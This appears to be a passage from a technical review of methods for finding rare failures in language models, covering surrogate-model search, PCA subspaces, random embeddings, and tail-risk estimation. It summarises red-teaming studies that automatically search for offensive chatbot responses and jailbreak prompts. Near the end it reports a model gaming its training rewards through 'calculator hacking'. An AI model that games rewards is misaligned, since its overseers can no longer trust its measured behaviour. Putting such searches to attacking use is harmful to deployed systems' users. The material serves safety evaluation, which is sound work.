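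ρ √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ≥ (y* − m) / s

If the best score is one standard deviation above m, ρ is at least 0.54. With a length scale of 0.5, the next point then lies within about 0.55 units of the best-scoring point, while random points in 768 dimensions are about 11 units apart.

The routine that maximises expected improvement also has to find that small neighbourhood. It often stalls when it starts only from random points, but Papenmeier and colleagues showed that the search becomes local if the routine also starts from slightly changed copies of the best points.

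TuRBO explicitly restricts its search to a box, the *trust region*, around the best point so far. The box grows after several improvements in a row and shrinks after several failures to improve. To produce each candidate, TuRBO copies the best point and gives each coordinate a 20/d chance of being replaced by a random value from the box, so each candidate differs from the best point in about 20 coordinates. It then draws a random function from the surrogate and evaluates the candidate where that function is highest.

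TuRBO's box limits how far it can search from its best point, but not in which direction. In high dimensions this limit is severe, since a box that covers 80% of the range of each of 768 coordinates has only about 10⁻⁷⁴ of the full volume. TuRBO can still find a distant failure if scores improve along the way, because the box moves with the best point. It will probably miss a failure that lies beyond a stretch of flat or falling scores, unless a restart begins beyond that stretch.

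A surrogate can still be poor inside a small box. Tang and Paulson (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, note that distances inside a box of side L in d dimensions grow in proportion to L√d. With a length scale of 0.5 and a side of 0.4 or 0.8, the local surrogate modelled points as nearly unrelated from 40 dimensions upwards. With a side of 0.1, the same length scale could make the surrogate too smooth to follow local changes. Tang and Paulson therefore let the expected length scale grow with L√d.

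### LABCAT and the points it discards

LABCAT, the local search that rotates its box to line up with score-weighted principal components, shows that a tester can use PCA without cutting anything. Each round, it describes every point x in new coordinates x′ with

x = RSx′ + c

where c is the best point so far, R is the rotation given by the components, and S stretches each axis according to its fitted length scale. The trust region is a cube in the new coordinates. R and S are both invertible, so in the original space the box has some width in every direction.

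To save computing time, LABCAT, by Visser and colleagues, deletes evaluated points that fall outside the trust region, oldest first, but keeps at least about seven per dimension. A starting point that scored well can therefore disappear from the surrogate once the trust region has settled far from it. In 768 dimensions, the minimum would be 5,376 points, so LABCAT would delete nothing until the search had made that many evaluations.

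The tests covered the 24 BBOB functions in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions. The rotation helped a lot on functions with a single optimum. On functions with many optima, which include all those used in the original PCA-BO experiments, removing the rotation or keeping more old points improved the results slightly. Visser and colleagues suggest that these slower versions explored more before settling. A tester looking for scattered failures would probably want one of them. Nobody has shown how LABCAT performs in hundreds of dimensions.

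### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The 2024 results made the full-space Gaussian process the method to beat, but later comparisons disagree about which methods outperform it. Doumont and colleagues matched it with a linear surrogate, but only after correcting a serious fault. They proved that an ordinary linear surrogate always sends the search to the edge of the box, and in some experiments the search went straight to the corners. Mapping the box onto a sphere removes this tendency because all points on a sphere are equally far from its centre.

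In 2026, Tang and Paulson compared their rescaled version of TuRBO with the original, the linear surrogate and the full-space method of Hvarfner and colleagues. Their version did best on three test functions in 50 and 100 dimensions and on a 60-dimensional route-planning task. Tang and colleagues later reported that a single shared length scale often improves the full-space method and keeps it competitive with other high-dimensional methods. The ranking seems to depend on the task and on details of the surrogate. The two Tang papers also share authors, who were testing their own proposals.

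One experiment by Doumont and colleagues suggests why such different surrogates do equally well. They compared the surrogates' predictions at evenly spread points, where the Gaussian process was generally more accurate than the linear model. The two were about equally accurate at the points a search would choose next, possibly because those points lie so close together that the score is nearly linear between them. A method can therefore do very well on these benchmarks without learning where high scores lie in the rest of the space, which a tester needs to know to find an isolated failure.

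Papenmeier and colleagues add that two of the most popular benchmarks have a simple structure that suits long length scales, so researchers may be tuning their methods to that structure. They also show that no choice of length scales lets a Gaussian process model a rapidly varying function globally in high dimensions. A failure score that jumps in many small places would be such a function.

These comparisons show that a search can do well in hundreds or thousands of dimensions without a variance cut. They don't include PCA-BO, so they don't show whether a cut would have helped or hurt on the same tasks. PCA-BO's fast start and early plateau were observed in the earlier BBOB tests.

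### Random embeddings

A tester who wants fewer dimensions can choose the subspace at random. REMBO, an early method of this kind, draws a d × r matrix A with independent normal entries, searches over r-dimensional points z, and evaluates the score at x = Az.

This works if only a few directions matter. Suppose the failure score depends on e directions, the orthonormal columns of a matrix B, so that f(x) = g(Bᵀx). The matrix BᵀA then has e rows and r columns of independent normal numbers. If r is at least e, its rows are linearly independent with probability 1. For any failing point x, there is therefore a z with

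BᵀAz = Bᵀx, and so f(Az) = f(x)

Every failure in the full space has a counterpart in the random subspace with the same score. This holds regardless of how much the data varies along the failure directions. A tester doesn't need to know which directions matter, only that there are at most r.

The guarantee holds only if the other directions have no effect on the score and the search can move as far as necessary. A language model may not meet these conditions. With 4,096 activations, a random 20-dimensional subspace contains on average 20/4,096, or 0.5%, of a given direction's squared length, so *a*, the length of the failure direction's projection, is about 0.07. If the model fails beyond 10 units along that direction, the search has to move about 143 units to reach the failure. If ordinary activation vectors have variance 1 in every direction, a typical one is only 64 units from the mean.

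Almost all of that 143-unit move goes along directions that are supposed to be irrelevant. In Salfati's experiment on GPT-2, small steps along each of the 768 components changed the model's predictions about equally, which suggests that few directions in a language model are irrelevant. Such a move might therefore break the model long before reaching the failure. Random embeddings are better suited to the engineering problems described earlier. For example, whether the simulated steel plate breaks depends mostly on three or four of its 869 directions.

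If the failure region is a small ball, every direction matters, so the guarantee no longer applies. For a ball of radius 2 centred 10 units away, the subspace comes no closer than 9.98 units to the centre. The chance that a random 20-dimensional subspace intersects the ball is below 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰, so redrawing the subspace will not help in practice.

The box creates a further difficulty. If each activation may vary only between −5 and 5, about 100 of the 4,096 coordinates in the 143-unit move would fall outside. Xu and colleagues describe how three methods deal with this:

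- REMBO moves every coordinate that is out of range back to the edge of the box. Here that would reduce the movement along the failure direction by only about 2.5%, but it also distorts the subspace near the edges.
- ALEBO only considers points Az that lie inside the box. Heading as directly as possible for the failure, it would have to stop after about 6 of the 10 units.
- HeSBO copies each of its r numbers into a random group of the original coordinates, sometimes with the sign reversed, so its points always fit in the box. Two important coordinates in the same group can then only move together or in opposite directions. With 20 groups and six important coordinates, the chance that all six land in different groups is 44%.

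A 20-dimensional random subspace contains very little of any one direction, but unlike PCA it doesn't favour some directions over others. PCA may keep all of a failure direction or none of it, and rerunning it on the same data gives the same subspace, whereas drawing a new random subspace gives another chance to capture more of that direction. Redrawing helps only modestly if each search starts from the mean. The best of 100 random subspaces typically contains about 0.95% of the failure direction's squared length, which cuts the distance to the failure from 143 units to about 103. Splitting a budget of 20,000 queries among those subspaces leaves only 200 for each.

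A search gains much more if each new subspace passes through the best point found so far. Suppose the score rises steadily along the failure direction, and the search moves 10 units in each subspace. It then gets about 0.7 units closer to the failure per subspace and reaches it after about 15 subspaces. The sideways parts of these moves point in unrelated directions, so the search ends up only about 40 units from where it started. TuRBO benefits in a similar way from changing about 20 random coordinates at a time. These small advances can't accumulate if the score is pass/fail.

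### Bayesian red teaming

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Lee and colleagues, who searched for offensive chatbot responses without reducing the dimension. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process over 768-dimensional sentence embeddings, with a Matérn kernel and one length scale per coordinate.

This was in 2023, before the work on length scales for high dimensions, but sentence embeddings avoid much of the problem. Because they all have length one, two embeddings are never more than 2 units apart, while random points in the box are about 11 units apart. A length scale near the usual default can therefore still produce useful correlations between prompts.

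The search picks its tests from a fixed pool. To make the largest pool, Lee and colleagues gave the language model Bloom the beginning of a list of "questions to ask someone" and collected a million different continuations. Other pools came from a second language model and from existing conversation datasets.

1. Query the chatbot with some random prompts from the pool and score its responses.
2. Choose up to 1,000 of the tested prompts that are as different from each other as possible, and fit the surrogate to them.
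3. Calculate the expected improvement of the untested prompts in the pool.
4. From the 200 best, choose a batch of ten that differ from each other, query the chatbot with them and return to step 2.

The quantity to maximise is the failure score minus a penalty for similarity,

f(u) − λ · SelfBLEU(u together with the failing prompts found so far)

Self-BLEU measures how many words and pairs of neighbouring words the prompts in a set share. The search raises λ when the failing prompts become too similar and lowers it when they are varied enough. Expected improvement normally compares each candidate with the best score so far. Here, any failure score above the threshold counts as 0 when the search calculates that best score, so one very offensive response doesn't make it harder for later failures to count as improvements.

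A second version also edits the prompts. One surrogate predicts which prompt in the pool could lead to the worst response after a few word replacements, and another chooses the replacements from a language model's suggestions. The table shows the share of 20,000 queries that made BlenderBot respond offensively. The last column is an estimate that assumes prompts fail at the same rate across the whole pool as in the random sample.

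| Pool | Prompts in the pool | Random choice | Search | Search with edits | Share of the pool's failures found by the search without edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Bloom | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% | 26% |
| Written by OPT-66B | 500,000 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 70.8% | 11% |
| ConvAI2 conversations | 116,000 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 44.0% | 67% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 63,000 | 2.8% | 7.0% | 41.3% | 79% |
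| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 63,000 | 25.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% | 63% |

On the Bloom pool, that comes to about 2,060 failures with the search and 7,820 with edits. In the smaller pools, the number of failing prompts limits the search. ConvAI2 contains only about 1,300, so even a perfect search without edits would have a success rate of about 6.4%. Editing exceeded that limit by creating prompts that were not in the pool.

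The search also found failures using prompts that were not offensive in themselves. When Lee and colleagues removed all offensive prompts from the Bloom pool, 0.6% of random tests failed. A version of the search that used a classifier's rating of each prompt raised the failure rate to 6.4%, or 15.6% with edits to the prompts.

These results show that a surrogate can guide a search through 768 embedding dimensions without PCA, at least when failures are fairly common. The Bloom pool contains about 8,000 failing prompts, enough for many of them to have failing neighbours. Lee and colleagues didn't test a version with PCA, so a subspace might have done better or worse.

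A very rare failure may not be in the pool. If it occurs once in a million prompts of this kind, a pool of a million has a 63% chance of containing an example. For a one-in-a-billion failure, the chance is 0.1%. If the pool contains a single example, 20,000 random picks would find it 2% of the time. The surrogate can improve on that only if similar prompts also have raised scores. A pool of short questions also leaves out failures that need a long conversation or an elaborate disguise, and replacing a few words won't produce them. Later methods search a continuous latent space and generate new prompts from it, which removes the fixed pool but again requires turning arbitrary points into sensible text.

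The diversity measure is also limited because it compares only the wording of prompts, not the responses. A thousand differently worded questions count as diverse even if they all lead to the same insult, but a prompt that differs by one word from a known failure gets a penalty, even if that word makes the chatbot do something much worse.

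## Testing whether a search has missed failures

Testers often know of some failures from other sources, such as manual red teaming or user complaints, and can check with few queries whether searching the PCA subspace could have found them. They should keep these failures out of the data used for PCA, because a failure that helped to choose the subspace will probably lie close to it.

### Projecting known failures

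Let x be a failing point and x̄ the mean that PCA subtracted. The share of the point's displacement that survives projection onto the retained subspace is

‖P(x − x̄)‖² / ‖x − x̄‖²

Under a 95% variance threshold, ordinary points keep about 95% of their squared displacement overall. If the known failures keep only 70%, they lie much further from the subspace than ordinary points, and the search may be unable to get near them.

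A high share is less informative. In the earlier 40-dimensional example, 99.8% of the failing point's squared distance survived, but PCA had dropped the one coordinate that made the model fail. Comparing the failing prompt with a nearly identical prompt that passes is a better test. If the two differ only in the dropped coordinate, none of the squared distance between them survives, so the share is zero.

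The tester can then run the model on the projected points to see whether it still fails. With activations, however, removing the discarded coordinates can break the model by itself, as it did in Salfati's experiment on GPT-2. It is safer to take a failing and a passing prompt with the same number of tokens and combine their activations:

| Kept coordinates from | Discarded coordinates from | What it means if the model fails |
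|---|---|---|
| Failing prompt | Passing prompt | A search starting from the passing prompt could have reached a failure |
| Passing prompt | Failing prompt | The discarded directions alone can cause a failure |

If neither combination fails, the failure depends on both parts, and a search that can't move along the discarded directions will miss it. The tester should also combine activations from pairs of passing prompts, since the mixing itself might make the model fail.

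Sentence embeddings need a different check, because a projected embedding may not correspond to any sentence. A tester with a pool of prompts can run the model on the 20 prompts closest to a known failure in the kept coordinates and on the 20 closest in all 768 coordinates. If the model fails far more often on the second group, the surrogate lacks coordinates it needs to predict failures.

These checks only cover failures that somebody has already found, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

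### Searching the discarded directions

To look for unknown failures, the tester can use part of the budget to search the discarded directions. A step that is too large may produce a state that no real prompt ever would. For example, if ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along a component, a step of 5 units is 50 standard deviations.

One way to keep points realistic is to combine the kept coordinates of a high-scoring point with the discarded coordinates of a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. This preserves any dependence among the discarded coordinates, though the two sets can still form unnatural combinations. Drawing the discarded coordinates from a normal distribution is riskier, because activations have heavy tails. When Parulekar and Liu tuned their sampler, versions based on a normal distribution had a median loss about five times as high as matched versions based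 on the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution.

Suppose PCA keeps 100 of 768 directions and the tester reserves 2,000 of 20,000 queries for the other 668. Taking one step each way along every discarded direction uses 1,336 queries and finds any failure that depends on a single discarded coordinate, if the step is long enough. Drawing all 668 coordinates at random does about as well in simple cases. For example, if the model fails when one normally distributed coordinate is more than three standard deviations above its mean, 2,000 random draws have a 93% chance of finding the failure.

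If two discarded coordinates must both be that high, stepping along one direction at a time never finds the failure, and random draws find it only 0.4% of the time. A graded score would help both approaches.

### Repeating the search with different settings

Repeating the search with different variance thresholds and starting points shows how much its results depend on those choices. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% on the same data keeps the existing components and adds more. If the search then finds a new kind of failure, the smaller subspace may have excluded it. If it finds nothing new, the larger subspace may be too hard to search with the same number of queries, so the tester should allow more.

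New starting points can change the whole subspace in PCA-BO. *Principal angles* measure how much two subspaces differ. If the rows of P₁ and P₂ are the components kept in two runs, the singular values of P₁P₂ᵀ are the cosines of these angles. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90° means one contains a direction orthogonal to the other subspace. The average squared cosine is a convenient measure of overlap.

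The baseline for this overlap is the average overlap between two random subspaces of the same size. If PCA-BO keeps 24 of 40 dimensions, that baseline is 60%, and any two subspaces must share at least eight directions. An overlap close to 60% between runs would suggest that PCA-BO picks its directions largely by chance, in which case several runs would cover more directions than one. If the overlap is close to 100%, further runs add little, and all the runs may leave out the same failure direction.

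Changing the failure score can also reveal new failures. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two scores for guiding TAP, a method that searches a tree of jailbreak prompts. One is a judge's rating of the response, and the other measures which continuations the model is likely to produce. TAP found partly different failures with each score.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many failures both have missed. If one search finds 40 failures, another finds 30, and 10 appear in both, the capture–recapture formula ecologists use to count animals gives a total of 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. The searches found 60 between them, so about 60 remain. But the formula assumes the searches are independent and all failures are equally easy to find. Two searches in the same PCA subspace violate both assumptions, and the estimate would leave out failures that neither could reach.

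### An experiment with planted failures

None of these checks tells a tester how often PCA loses failure directions in general. To measure that, one needs failures whose directions and probabilities are known in advance. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Collect activations from ten million tokens of ordinary text at one layer of a small open model. Remove the massive activations and run PCA.
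2. Choose several components of high rank, several near the 95% cut and several far below it.
3. For each component, set a limit that one in 10,000 ordinary activations exceeds. The model counts as failing beyond this limit. About 1,000 of the collected activations will lie beyond it, enough to set it accurately without assuming a normal distribution.
4. Make two failure scores for each component, one that rises steadily towards the limit and one that only records pass or fail.
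5. Run every search method with 2,000 queries, including its starting points, and repeat with many random seeds.
6. Report the share of runs that find the failure, separately for each group of components and each type of score.

Random sampling from ordinary activations should find the failure in 18% of runs whatever the component's rank, which provides a check on the setup. The other methods differ from each other in ways that help to separate possible causes:

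| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| PCA-BO and the same method without weights | The effect of weighting by score |
| Unweighted PCA and a random subspace of the same size | The effect of choosing directions by variance |
| Random subspace and full-dimensional search | The effect of searching fewer dimensions |
| Full-dimensional search and random sampling | Whether the surrogate helps at all |

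All the methods should start from the same ordinary activations. If they started from points spread evenly over a box, a component's rank in ordinary text would hardly affect whether PCA-BO kept it.

The limits of the search space matter just as much. Suppose a component has a standard deviation of 0.1 and every method may move between −5 and 5 along it. If its values are normally distributed, the planted failure begins at about 0.37, so nearly half of the points chosen at random from the box would fail. It would be fairer to limit each point's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations within the directions that the method searches. The tester could set this limit so that 99.9% of ordinary activations fall below it.

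The number of seeds limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. Raponi et al. and Santoni et al. both used 30 runs per function, which gives a success rate of 50% a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reliably telling a method that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 93 runs of each.

Planting the failure in the scoring rule tests only the search. A tester could instead add code that makes the model insert a harmful phrase whenever the coordinate passes its limit, which would also test the judge. Training the model to fail would be even more realistic, but the tester would no longer know the failure's exact direction or probability.

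Planted failures may also differ from natural ones. Software testers face the same problem when they insert bugs into a program to see how many their tools catch. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that such bugs can be as realistic as real ones, and that the number left uncaught is the best available guide to how many real bugs remain. That argument is weaker for language models, because nobody has a comparable catalogue of typical failure directions. Natural failures probably involve mixtures of components, so the experiment should include some mixtures as well as failures along a single component, which are easy to plant.

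### The state of direct evidence

Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a language model.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest comparison. To generate a prompt, it maps 200 random numbers to 40 token embeddings, then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token. In the main version, the generated embeddings vary most in the directions where the model's own token embeddings vary most. The alternative uses a random projection that ignores this structure.

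They drew 100 prompts with each version for four models and measured the length of the responses, since very long responses waste computing power. For Qwen3.5-9B, the median rose from 2,369 tokens with the plain projection to the limit of 20,003 with the main version. It also rose for two other models, but fell from 125 to 70 for OLMo-3-7B. The choice of projection can therefore greatly change how often a test produces failures, and following the variance often helped here. However, the comparison used random draws rather than a search, and neither version applied a variance threshold, so it doesn't show what happens to discarded directions.

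Testers could use a benchmark by Wu and Hilton instead of planting failures. For three small models and eight kinds of random input, it lists 256 tokens that the model rarely predicts and the probability of each. Wu and Hilton also calculate the shortest move in whitened activation space that makes the model predict a given token. A tester could measure how much of this move PCA would discard for each token, then check whether a search in the retained subspace misses the tokens for which PCA discards the most.

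### What finding nothing shows

Suppose a tester draws n prompts independently from some distribution and none leads to a failure. If the failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 20,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.015%. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could produce up to 150,000 failures daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million prompts. These figures assume that the judge catches every failure. If it misses 30% of them, the limit for 20,000 prompts rises to about 0.021%.

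The limit applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. The formula does not work for points chosen by an optimiser, because they are neither independent nor drawn from that distribution. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the model failed on 31% of ordinary points, a search along the kept diagonal could make 20,000 queries without finding any of those failures. Applying the formula to that search would give a limit of 0.015%, about 2,000 times lower than the actual failure rate.

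A tester can search for failures and still get a valid upper limit on the failure rate by choosing some of the queries at random. If 2,000 of the 20,000 queries are random draws and none fails, the failure rate is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. The other 18,000 queries may reveal a failure, but they can't lower this limit.

Random draws also help testers estimate how much they haven't seen. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a biologist's count of species and uses the Good–Turing estimator. The estimator divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of draws to approximate the chance that the next draw will be a new kind. If 20,000 random prompts produce 60 kinds of response that appear only once, the chance that the next prompt produces an unseen kind is about 0.3%. Most unseen kinds may be harmless, and the estimate depends on how finely the tester divides responses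 into kinds.

Some newer methods try to map failures instead of only looking for the worst one. *ProEval* (2026) warns that methods for optimising prompts can leave vast regions unexplored. It uses a Gaussian process to estimate which parts of the input space lie above the failure threshold. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) searches for varied prompts to fill in a two-dimensional map of behaviour. A tester can use such maps to see which areas lack data, but only along the coordinates the maps use.

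### Repeated responses to the same prompt

A search can also miss a failure at a point it has tested, because language models usually generate text partly at random. If a prompt leads to a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts, a search that tests it once will almost always record a pass.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. It first took the single response each model produces when it always picks the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 responses per request.

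| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one response each | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge, since even a low rate of false alarms can produce many of them over 10,000 responses. Still, a single response is a poor guide to whether a prompt is safe.

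To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing responses from an unsafe version of the model that they create by steering its activations. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method works only if the unsafe version can produce every response that the original can. A search confined to a subspace fails the equivalent condition because it can't reach points outside that subspace.

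### Estimates below the reach of random sampling

Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities for their benchmark from 4.3 billion random inputs per model and input type, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. Two of the methods search for inputs that make the model predict the target token, and two extrapolate from ordinary activations.

Wu and Hilton found that the search methods performed best in their comparison, but only after they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know. Parulekar and Liu show that without this adjustment, the search methods often estimate a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because they find no input that triggers them. Every one of those tokens does occur, so the searches clearly missed inputs that trigger them.

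The better extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion combinations. The method rarely returns zero, but it tends to overestimate because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu instead approach the failure in stages. They sample activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, keep those closest to producing the target token, make varied copies of them and repeat. They estimate the failure's probability by multiplying the fractions kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep a tenth give an estimate of 10⁻⁹. This method had a lower squared error on a logarithmic scale than the extrapolation method on all three models, but extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalised much more than overestimates. All of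 this evidence comes from models with at most four layers and failures that consist of a single token.

Eshra and colleagues applied the same staged approach to prompts for full-size models. They used 200 to 3,700 queries per estimate to measure how often prompts from their distribution led to responses of at least 20,000 tokens. With the same prompt distribution, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, it was 0.03%. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they checked, but taking the token embeddings from a different model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

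### Forecasts from ordinary use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a test set of prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a given behaviour. They measure the probability p that each test prompt produces the behaviour, convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts.

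Suppose the top 1% of prompts have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line predicts that it will shrink by another third each time the top fraction becomes ten times smaller. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict results for sets of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasting method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so a tester can't use points that an optimiser chose as its input. Jones and colleagues note that optimisers can miss a behaviour by searching the wrong space, or find one that is too rare to matter.

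OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next response, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For kinds whose rate later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For the kinds where they could also test prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time and the chosen prompts 54%. The chosen prompts were therefore a poor guide to how rates changed in ordinary use, even though they came from real users.

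The simulation was much less reliable for some behaviours. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would do "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards, 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. They set the detection limit for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which is 30 times the rate of a one-in-a-million failure.
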